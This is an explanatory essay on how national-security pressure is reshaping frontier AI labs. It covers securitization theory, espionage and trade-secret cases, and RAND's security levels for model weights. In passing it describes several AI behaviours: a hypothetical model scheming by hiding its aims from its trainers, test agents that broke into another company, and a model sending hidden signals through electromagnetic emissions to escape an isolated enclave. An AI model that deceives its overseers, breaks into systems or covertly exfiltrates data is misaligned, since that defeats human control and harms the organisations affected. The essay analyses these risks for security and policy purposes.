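# How national-security measures are changing frontier AI labs, and whether the labs remain civilian

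## What it means for a civilian lab to be securitized

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They sell chatbots, coding tools and access to their models, mostly to businesses and the public, and they answer to investors. But a foreign intelligence service would also want their most valuable assets.

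A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in a file, and anyone who copies the file and has the hardware can run the model without the lab's permission. A lab also owns algorithmic methods, which are ways of preparing data, designing networks and running training that get more ability out of the same computing power. Researchers carry much of that knowledge in their heads and take it with them when they change jobs. Computing clusters are harder to steal because they are buildings full of specialised chips, but an attacker can sabotage them or cut their power. A lab also has models that it has trained but not released. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use such models internally, notes that a lab can use them for its most important activity, the research that produces the next model.

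Labs already consider some of these unreleased models too powerful for an ordinary launch. Because its Mythos model is skilled at cyber operations, Anthropic kept it from the general public and gave it to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats that decision as conceding the central premise behind state control, that some capabilities matter too much to be ordinary products. This slightly overstates the concession, since a company can hold a product back without agreeing that a government should make the decision. Still, once a lab describes its own model as dangerous in the wrong hands, officials will ask who should have access to it.

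### Framing a threat, and acting on it

The term securitization comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international-relations scholars. In *Security* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory, treating security as a type of politics that can attach to almost any issue. Someone with standing, usually an official, presents a development as a threat to the survival of something valued, most often the state, and argues that ordinary procedure cannot cope with it. If the relevant audience agrees, it will accept measures it would otherwise have resisted, such as secrecy, emergency powers or decisions by a small circle. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compares the declaration to making a promise or naming a ship, because the speaker does something by saying it. By declaring a threat, the speaker claims a special right to use whatever means are necessary.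 Wæver adds that power holders can always try this to gain control of an issue.

For Buzan and his co-authors, an issue "is securitized only if and when the audience accepts it as such". Until then there is only an attempt, which they call a securitizing move. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of later scholarship, identifies the audience as one of the least developed parts of the original theory, since its founders never specified how to recognise acceptance or whose acceptance counts. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to persuade the British public to support invading Iraq, but he won the vote in Parliament, which was enough to go ahead. The review also covers scholars who think securitization doesn't need a dramatic declaration. They argue that security takes hold through databases, technical systems and ordinary laws, run day to day by professionals. This version fits AI labs fairly well,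 because much of the national-security pressure on them comes through contract clauses, testing agreements and security requirements.

The framing and the measures need separate attention because either can occur without the other. An official can call AI a matter of national survival and change nothing, and a lab can lock down its servers against criminals without anyone invoking national security. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, shows that two governments can also adopt much the same measure on different terms. The European Union's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, under powers published in the EU's AI Act. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government access before release, but a classified threshold determines which models it covers. Only the American arrangement has secret criteria,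 and securitization theory is concerned with this kind of move out of public view. This does not imply that the threat is imaginary, and RUSI accepts that frontier AI in some respects warrants the attention of security agencies.

The choice of words affects which agency takes charge. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded twenty-five US texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and found that the official ones used two vocabularies. The language of threat describes an adversary and an urgent problem, and makes secrecy and unconstrained action seem justified. The language of risk describes diffuse future harms, to be addressed through precaution, safety margins and familiar kinds of regulation. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI leaned towards risk. The sample was small and favoured government documents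 that already discussed security or risk, so the study cannot show how common either vocabulary is. It does show that calling AI a security issue can put either a safety regulator or an intelligence agency in charge.

Labs have helped build the national-security framing themselves. In 2025 the federal government asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds the language of national security throughout the major companies' replies. The paper treats this language as an argument against regulation, because rules that slow the leading companies look reckless if the country's survival depends on leading in AI. But an official who wants more control can use the same premise, since it would be odd to leave a technology that decides national survival entirely to vendors. The audience for such claims also has trouble checking them. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025)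 predicts that securitization will succeed more easily for abstract, future systems than for published research and open-source tools, which people have experienced directly.

A security framing can also present humanity, rather than the nation, as under threat. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique of a widely read 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, borrows from the political scientist Nathan Sears the claim that national framings repeatedly beat humanity-wide ones in the twentieth century, and that this is why states failed to remove the existential threats they faced. Members of the Copenhagen School worried about a related trap. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates it with the security dilemma, in which one state takes a precaution, others cannot tell whether it is defensive and take their own, and everyone ends up less safe. For labs,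 these precautions concern ownership and access. The Cairo Review argues that if Beijing concludes that American labs belong to a national-security project, both governments come under pressure to pull their labs closer.

### Selling, being secured and being directed

A phrase like "working with the Pentagon" can cover three different relationships, each of which can exist without the others. A lab may sell to the military, receive the kind of protection that a state gives to military assets, or take direction from national-security authorities about what it builds and releases.

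Selling to the military is the most visible form of securitization. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) counted nine notable AI firms with more than $5.8 billion between them earmarked for Defense Department work in the last fiscal year, well under one per cent of a Pentagon budget of nearly $1 trillion. Such sales are not new in Silicon Valley. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957, made silicon semiconductors under defence contracts, and a later generation of companies turned to consumers. A seller can set terms or walk away. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government environments while refusing two uses, mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and its attempt to set these terms brought it into conflict with the Pentagon in early 2026.

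Whether a lab is secured depends on who guards it and against whom. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, instructs agencies to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the most advanced AI technologies. Agencies may share threat intelligence, join in mock attacks on AI systems, help vet staff, help protect data centres and give technical support similar to what defence suppliers get. A lab could accept all of this without ever selling the armed forces a licence. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for protecting AI from sophisticated adversaries, includes national deterrence strategies, in which a state would signal to hostile nations that it will defend AI systems. The state would then be promising to retaliate for attacks on a private data centre, though the owner would still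 choose what to train there.

Direction begins when someone outside the company can make that choice, or can decide when a model is released and who may use it. It can come from civilian officials as well as the military. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two of its models.

In practice one relationship can grow out of another, and the change is likely to appear in the contract. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system on which US personnel depend unless the government knows and approves. It also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and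 Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements. A lab that accepts such terms gives up some control over the copy it delivers. It keeps control of its other models and its next training run, unless it has come to depend on the customer too heavily to refuse its demands.

Several US bodies share this work:

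- The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, buys AI for the armed forces, partly through its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) spies on foreign communications, protects classified networks and helps companies guard AI technology through its AI Security Center.
- The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies, including their collection on foreign AI.
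- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements with the labs.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce, administers export controls.
- The Department of Energy oversees seventeen national laboratories and leads the Genesis Mission, a programme that applies AI to science.
- The President's assistants for national security and for science and technology coordinate policy from the White House.

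### From ordinary company to state project

Nationalization in the strict sense, where the state takes ownership, is the far end of a range of state control. The Cairo Review suggests looking beyond ownership to who has custody of the systems, who can authorize their release, who controls access and who has the final right to decide. It helps to distinguish four positions along this range.

| Position | Owner | Who decides on training and release | What the state gets |
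|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Private | The company, under general law | The same product as other customers |
| Contractor | Private | The company, except for what it delivers to the government | Models and services on negotiated terms |
| Strategic infrastructure | Private | The company, but officials can inspect, delay or attach conditions | Early access, regular reporting, priority in a crisis |
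| State project | Public or private | The government | Control of the programme |

A lab would probably move along this range in stages. The Cairo Review expects the government to gain visibility first, through reporting and testing. Conditional permission would follow, giving officials a say over risky releases, and then operational integration, with classified development and government priority over computing capacity. It describes the United States in mid-2026 as well short of formal nationalization but already engaged in soft nationalization, a gradual increase in government control over labs that stay privately owned. This is one analyst's judgement. A lab may also move faster on some dimensions than on others. For example, a company might give officials early access to every model while keeping control of its weights, staff and release decisions.

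At the upper end of securitization, ownership is a poor guide to state control, because a privately owned lab may be under a great deal of it or rather little. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a government that shuts down all rival efforts by monopolising the computing power needed for frontier training, without buying or seizing any company. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* observes that much of the supply chain for America's bombers and submarines is private, so a state can keep its most sensitive secrets inside companies without absorbing the industry.

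The range of state control is different in China, where the party-state can already influence firms through model registration, data rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, which The Cairo Review calls state steering. Seizing the labs would put at risk the researchers and commercial energy that make them useful. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) weighs company and national projects against a third option, a US-led partnership of allied governments and firms, partly on the ground that a private actor lacks the legitimacy to make decisions for humanity as a whole.

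### The civilian-first premise

Many arguments about AI risk assume that the first AI system with a given dangerous capability will exist in a civilian organisation rather than a military or intelligence one. This assumption is called the civilian-first premise. A dangerous capability is one that could cause mass harm or loss of human control, such as expert-level cyberattack, help with biological weapons or autonomous AI research. The premise applies to each capability separately, so it may be true for cyberattack but false for another capability. It concerns when a system first exists, which can be well before the public hears of it.

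Novel and world-changing capabilities are most likely to emerge first at the frontier, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and a small number of firms build frontier systems. These firms also have the talent. *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, contrasts AI with uranium enrichment and the lunar module, which private firms helped to build but the US government planned, scheduled and coordinated. The Hamiltonian Journal describes the Genesis Mission as a government-laboratory platform with no mechanism for bringing in the scale of private industry. The White House memorandum orders agencies to close a gap between the models available to the public and those available to national-security staff, but that order concerns the workforce at large and does not show what a secret programme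 might have.

Whether a lab is civilian determines who first has to deal with a loss of control. Suppose a new model can do AI research by itself and hides its aims from the people training it, the scenario that *AI Behind Closed Doors* calls scheming. In a company, employees have to notice the problem and decide whether to keep the model running. They work under the firm's own safety policies and general law, they can argue with management or resign, and outside testers, customers or rival researchers may catch what they missed. In a military or intelligence programme, the same people work within a chain of command, and classification limits who may learn that anything went wrong. Inspectors general and congressional committees meeting in closed session still provide oversight, but few of these overseers will have trained a model.

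A company is not necessarily safer than a government programme. Government programmes have long experience of restricting access to dangerous things, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* takes seriously the possibility that private firms will be unable to keep very powerful AI safe and secure. A company can also hide a troubling internal model, which is why *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends tripwires, access limits and dedicated oversight for models that are never released. But published safety policies, independent evaluation and whistleblower protection are tools for a civilian company, and they may not cover the first dangerous system if it appears somewhere else.

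The premise could fail because a government builds such a system first. It could also fail without a government breakthrough, if the capability appears in a privately owned lab where national-security authorities in practice govern the people, premises, information and decisions. Such a lab would be a de facto military site. *Security Rendered Total*, an abstract for a January 2027 conference, goes further and holds that dual-use technology, which serves both civilian and military ends, dissolves the line between the two spheres. That is roughly right for the technology, since the same model can help an accountant and a targeting officer. It is much less true of the organisation, because one can still ask who has the power to stop a training run and whether an engineer who finds a fault in the model may tell anyone outside.

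## Espionage and trade-secret theft as a cause of tighter security

Fear of theft gives labs a reason to restrict their staff and officials a reason to offer protection. The public evidence comes from a handful of varied cases: an engineer copied files, a hacker read internal messages, competitors allegedly trained their models on the output of a lab's models, and someone hid a microphone behind a television. Who stood to gain matters in each case, because a company facing a foreign intelligence service has a strong claim on the state's help, whereas the courts and ordinary corporate security can usually deal with a disloyal employee or a business rival.

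American law similarly distinguishes trade-secret theft from economic espionage. Prosecutors can charge trade-secret theft no matter who benefits, and each count carries up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen, but prosecutors must show that the accused knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls economic espionage the charge of choice at a time when Washington presents AI theft as a national-security problem.

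### Linwei Ding and Google's data-centre secrets

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019, worked on the systems that run its AI supercomputers. Between May 2022 and May 2023 he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's own AI chips, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later alleged more than 1,000. The files described the hardware and software used to train large models, so a thief would still have had to build the data centre and train a model.

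While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document he circulated that November, which proposed replicating and upgrading Google's computing platform, then adapting it to "China's national conditions". Prosecutors alleged that while Ding was in China, an intern used his identification card to make it seem that he was at his desk. In December, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer. Google detected the copying and reported it, and federal agents arrested him in March 2024.

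The original indictment, which the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, contained four counts of trade-secret theft. By the trial in January 2026, there were seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, and the jury convicted the defendant on all fourteen.

Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage on 20 August 2026. Before the trial, Ding had argued that he couldn't be guilty of espionage because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria rejected this, Courthouse News reported, because the statute requires no contact with a government. Prosecutors therefore had to prove only what Ding knew or intended when he was uploading the files. In June 2026 Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, but he put off a decision about the Chinese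 government. His reasons for the acquittal, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), were that nothing at trial had tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government, and that Ding seemed to have formed a plan to make money off that government only between September and December 2023, when he had already finished uploading.

The ruling is worse for the prosecution than The Next Web's summary suggests, which is that prosecutors failed to prove Ding was working for China. They needed to prove less than that and still failed.

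In September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than twelve months in prison. Chhabria thought the usual range of zero to six months was too light for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Ding is appealing.

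Law360's *USA v. Ding* quotes Chhabria as saying in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if another country had been involved. In October 2026, after Ding was sentenced, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions concern the theft of trade secrets, so they don't contradict the acquittal, but they made the case a matter of foreign policy again after it had been reduced to ordinary theft.

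### The 2023 break-in at OpenAI

An outsider hacked into OpenAI in 2023 and took details about GPT-4, then its most advanced model. OpenAI told Reuters, for a November 2026 investigation carried by The Indian Express, that the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. If so, any employee's login would have given access to details of the company's most valuable product. The New York Times, which revealed the break-in in 2024, reported that OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

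The incident nonetheless became part of an argument about China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He feared that Chinese agents could infiltrate the company and study its technology, and he shared the memo with some board members after the break-in. The break-in supported his claim that OpenAI was easy to penetrate, but it was not evidence that China had penetrated it.

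### Rivals at home and distillers abroad

Labs also accuse one another. In August 2025 xAI filed a civil suit against Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. The supposed beneficiary was another American lab. In July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, and Fortune listed stolen laptops, moles and "recruiting-as-espionage" among Apple's claims. Even without foreign adversaries, labs would have reasons to monitor what engineers download in their last weeks at work.

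In distillation, a developer trains its model on another model's answers. It can collect them by opening accounts with the lab that runs the model and sending many questions, without breaking into the lab's systems. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, doing this with its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using fraudulent accounts for the same purpose. Both labs rely on their own records of who used their products, and neither accusation is a court finding.

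The White House has accused China of distillation on an industrial scale and, The Next Web reports, promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In accusing China, it overlooks the distinction between a company in China and the Chinese government, which undid the espionage case against Ding. It is also unclear how far distillation counts as theft in the usual sense, since the labs sell the answers used for it. The distiller most obviously breaks the terms of that sale.

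### The recording device

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder in one of its San Francisco offices. It was folded in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in a conference room where executives met and briefed government officials. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man* (2026), citing the criminal complaint, describes the device as a $24 hobbyist circuit board with a microphone and a camera sensor. OpenAI used its own AI to identify a suspect and installed a camera in the room. Prosecutors allege that the camera then recorded Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer hired in July 2025, checking behind the television. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

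Prosecutors allege in the complaint that Alfozan asked an internal tool where the company's leaders and outside partners held their meetings. They also cite chatbot questions about capturing audio and encrypting a memory card, sent from an account associated with his wife. No camera recorded anyone installing the device. OpenAI recovered no files from the device's memory card and said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

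Prosecutors told the court on 23 November that they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI throughout September. Many touched on "what may be trade secrets". The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that he allegedly sorted the files by date, renamed them by content and uploaded some to Dropbox, and that his phone held a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership with another company. The Justice Department says the device was installed around 28 September, two days before it was found. If that date is right, most of the September recordings must have been made with another recorder, or with the same one in another place.

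The suspicion of a Saudi connection rests on Alfozan's contacts, document searches and travel. An unnamed member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors quote an exchange in which this person wrote that the country needed him more than the United States did, and Alfozan replied "100", a common way of agreeing. They allege that he searched OpenAI's internal documents for executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and for the officials likely to meet Saudi ministers. He had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October, and prosecutors say a Saudi military official paid for the tickets on which his wife and baby left the day after his arrest. His lawyers say he had booked the trip in advance, had an interview for US citizenship in November, and has no covert ties to the Saudi government. Alfozan denies stealing secrets for that government.

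These contacts are hard to interpret because Saudi Arabia is also a customer and investor. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* notes that Humain, a state-backed Saudi company, put $3 billion into xAI and is planning a large data centre with it. A royal who courts an OpenAI engineer may be using him as a spy, or may just want to hire him. In October prosecutors wrote that Alfozan might have wanted to enrich himself, to help a foreign government, or both.

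Alfozan is charged with intercepting oral communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years, and has pleaded not guilty. The indictment of 27 October includes neither trade-secret theft nor economic espionage (Tom's Hardware, *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings*, 2026). In mid-November prosecutors said that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. On 24 November Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying that "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now". At the same hearing a prosecutor said that there were 540 recordings in total and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer (The Times of Israel, *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*). The next day the government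 asked for his return to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a hearing on the request was scheduled for 3 December. Trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to seek a delay.

Judge Tse's "right now" deserves some weight, because the investigation continues and prosecutors have said more serious charges are possible. Prosecutors have also proved a Saudi link inside an American technology company before. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform. A second Twitter employee left the country before prosecutors could charge him, which helps explain why they are worried about Alfozan's passport.

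### From a case to a control

OpenAI introduced its best-known security restrictions more than a year before the recorder was found. In July 2025, Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* relayed a Financial Times report that the company had put fingerprint scanners and security airlocks in its offices, strengthened the physical security of its data centres and enlarged its cybersecurity team. Under a practice called information tenting, it limited which employees could see sensitive work, such as new algorithms, and where they could discuss it. It also cut its computers off from the wider internet by default and required approval for any outside connection.

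OpenAI described itself as a target of Chinese rivals, and it introduced the restrictions about half a year after DeepSeek's breakthrough. If OpenAI was worried about distillation, however, fingerprint scanners would not help, because distillation is done through the public product. To prevent it, a lab has to check who its customers are and look for suspicious patterns of use. Information tenting works against insiders by limiting how many projects each employee knows about, and so how much a departing engineer can take along. In the summer of 2025, many OpenAI employees were receiving offers from Meta, some with signing bonuses reportedly as high as nine figures. Wilkins also raises this explanation, and notes that OpenAI had signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department about a month earlier. The same restrictions would hamper a spy, an employee leaving for Meta and a careless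 employee, so a lab can adopt them without deciding which threat it has in mind, and still cite the foreign one in public.

People who worked at OpenAI tell a different story, in which the danger was obvious and the company was slow to act. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that some employees had raised concerns with top leaders and the board since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic. Their complaints were specific:

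- OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so that anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work.
- Much of its research documentation was on GitHub and Slack, where a determined intruder could find it.
- Three of the people said that the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers stress-test new models, even though employees often modified them.

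The repository's size and disorder may once have protected it, because an intruder would have had trouble finding anything. AI agents can now search that much material.

OpenAI disputes part of this. It told Reuters that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, that the shared repository contains no model weights, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. It says its approach to security is strong under Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer since October 2024. A spokesperson called the protection of its technology "a matter of national importance". The two accounts are partly compatible, because most of the complaints are about past practices and OpenAI mostly describes current ones. The critics were anonymous and the company had a reputation to defend, so neither is a neutral source. But an outside test supports the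 critics on one point. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI said they had used an Anthropic model to break into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and then reached internal systems, including the shared repository.

The events of that summer seem to have changed OpenAI's priorities more than espionage had. Also in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face, which drew the White House's attention. In August Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to its security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. Nobody has said publicly which event prompted him, but he acted before the security team found the recorder, and the recent trouble had come from OpenAI's own agents and from friendly hackers. The Alfozan case may have added to the effort. In November, after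 Reuters had asked for comment, OpenAI announced that it was planning its "next internal security sprint".

Commercial rivalry also discourages tighter security. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security", even with the country's greatest adversaries in mind. Every extra approval slows research, and both OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public. Both have also kept a fairly open research culture, partly because good researchers like it. In late October, a startup called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked Anthropic and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data accessed included business contacts and basic account records.

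Officials have drawn broader conclusions from the Alfozan case than prosecutors have. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* recalls that Kash Patel, the FBI director, said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's "superintelligence technology". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the case showed why winning the race to superintelligence was "a national security prerogative". After the first meeting of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which he chairs, he said in an interview reported by Asianet Newsable that the case showed how far people will go to overtake the United States. He added that state-sponsored espionage was a reality, but did not say this case was an example. In the Copenhagen School's terms this is a careful securitizing move, because each statement is defensible but together they suggest a foreign plot that nobody has been charged with.

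The current policies predate the case, so it did not cause them. The White House memorandum and the Commerce Secretary's order to Anthropic both date from June 2026. The promise to share intelligence about distillation also came before the recorder incident. President Trump had named Clayton to lead the force on 4 October, as Gizmodo reported, five days before the arrest. The case gave officials a vivid example for a policy they already had, at a company that had good reason to agree with them about the threat.

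The cases of Ding and Alfozan also support only part of the policy. Both men were employees with US permanent residency, so the cases are directly relevant to how labs vet foreign staff and how much any one engineer can see. Prosecutors have accused neither man of taking model weights. The argument for protecting weights at the top of RAND's security levels, against the most capable states, therefore rests on what such a state could do with them, since none of these cases shows a state trying to take them.

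## What protection against a hostile state requires

A state that stole a frontier model's weights would avoid nearly all the cost of making the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas running a model costs a fraction of a cent per page of text. To run the stolen model, a thief would need only hardware and the model's architecture, which the weights might reveal. *AI Security Priorities* adds that many safeguards are in the weights, so a thief could remove them and pass on an unrestricted copy.

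RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at frontier labs and government specialists, and compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They range from cracking passwords to taking over the building by military force. Others include exploiting unpatched software, bribing employees, sending intelligence operatives to apply for jobs, compromising suppliers, and picking up the electromagnetic signals computers emit. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Some are cheap. For example, a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

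A lab can't make up for a gap in one defense by spending more on another. Flawless software will not protect the weights if a second copy is on a poorly guarded server or an engineer takes a bribe.

### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

RAND sorted attackers by the resources behind a single operation, then defined a security level to match each class.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Typical measures added at this level |
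|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, commercial security tools, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Few people with access to weights, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
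| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state infrastructure | Hardware limits on output, encryption of weights while in use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | A completely isolated network, mathematically verified hardware, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

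Each security level includes the protections of the levels below it. SL2 mostly consists of applying ordinary security measures thoroughly, and it does not cover insiders. At SL3 the lab assumes that the attacker may already work there, so even authorised staff reach the weights through software that makes copying difficult. At SL4 the lab no longer trusts software for its most critical protections and moves them into hardware. At SL5 it cuts the weights off from the outside world except when the model is serving users. RAND called for new hardware to protect the weights then, because nobody knew how to defend an internet-connected system with standard products against a determined and capable state.

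The definitions are also more cautious at the higher levels. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, but an SL5 system only "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not achievable at the time and that reaching it would probably take help from the national-security community.

All of this is expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about states. Some thought SL3 would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable attackers. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND gives good reasons to suspect that public estimates are too low. States hide their successful operations and reuse tools they have already paid for, so the price of developing a tool overstates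 the cost of one more attack.

### What the SL5 Standard asks for

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the top level into a draft specification. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from labs, data-centre operators and government specialists. The draft is meant for a lab that is close to automating AI research. Such a lab might earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it, which would make heavy isolation less costly.

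The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Many of its controls are general requirements that leave details to each organisation, and an overlay supplies those details and adds guidance. For example, the catalogue requires organisations to restrict unescorted entry to people with suitable authorisation, and the overlay specifies the highest of five tiers of staff vetting. The overlay's first version has 43 controls in 10 families and covers only measures that take years to prepare. By comparison, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a general guide for developers, accepts the catalogue's existing baseline for high-impact systems as one way to protect unreleased weights. The SL5 overlay assumes that most of the controls in such baselines are already in place and adds to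 them.

Staff would work on protected models inside Red Zones, which follow parts of ICD 705, the directive for rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling would form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code required them. People would enter through interlocking doors that admit one person at a time, and could not bring in wireless devices, cameras or microphones. The weights would be kept in Weight Enclaves, isolated parts of the network that each occupy a single site and have their own shielded racks. The extra shielding is partly a precaution against the model, because an advanced system might manipulate its computer's electromagnetic emissions to send hidden messages.

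The hardware has to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the computer around it. An AI chip would need to deny that computer access to its memory, encrypt its traffic with other chips and run only approved code. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this, and that commercial designs do not account for physical attacks. A lab cannot add the missing features after it buys the chips, so it must ask for them years earlier, before the manufacturer finalises the design for production.

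The standard bases each worker's vetting and monitoring on what that person can access. Only top-tier staff may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. A top-tier staff member must escort visiting technicians throughout. Staff in the higher tiers must report foreign contacts and travel, and those who look after the model weights must accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company.

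The Task Force wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Six months may be enough to change procedures, but it is far too short to build a shielded data centre or design a chip. The timetable may still be too slow. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, and a remark by Anthropic's chief executive in January 2026 that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor. If either is right, such systems could arrive before the facilities needed to protect them are built.

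### How a slow connection protects weights

One of the draft's main defences is a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the output of language models, explains that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, no attacker can have stolen more than ten gigabytes, whatever method they used.

If a model's weights take up one terabyte, copying them out over a connection limited to one megabit per second would take about 93 days. Over a fast office connection of one gigabit per second, it would take a little over two hours. Hardware enforces the limit, so an attacker who controls all the software inside the enclave cannot raise it. However, the slow connection can still carry about 20,000 words of plain text a second, enough to steal a good deal of internal research.

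But a limit of one megabit per second would not be enough by itself. The attackers that SL5 is meant to stop can spend years on an operation, and one who compressed the weights to a quarter of their size would need only 23 days. The lab would have to notice the leak in time or choose a lower limit. For the theft of the full terabyte to take ten years, the limit would have to be about 25 kilobits per second, or roughly 500 words per second. Thiergart and colleagues leave the limit to be set according to the size of the model and the threat.

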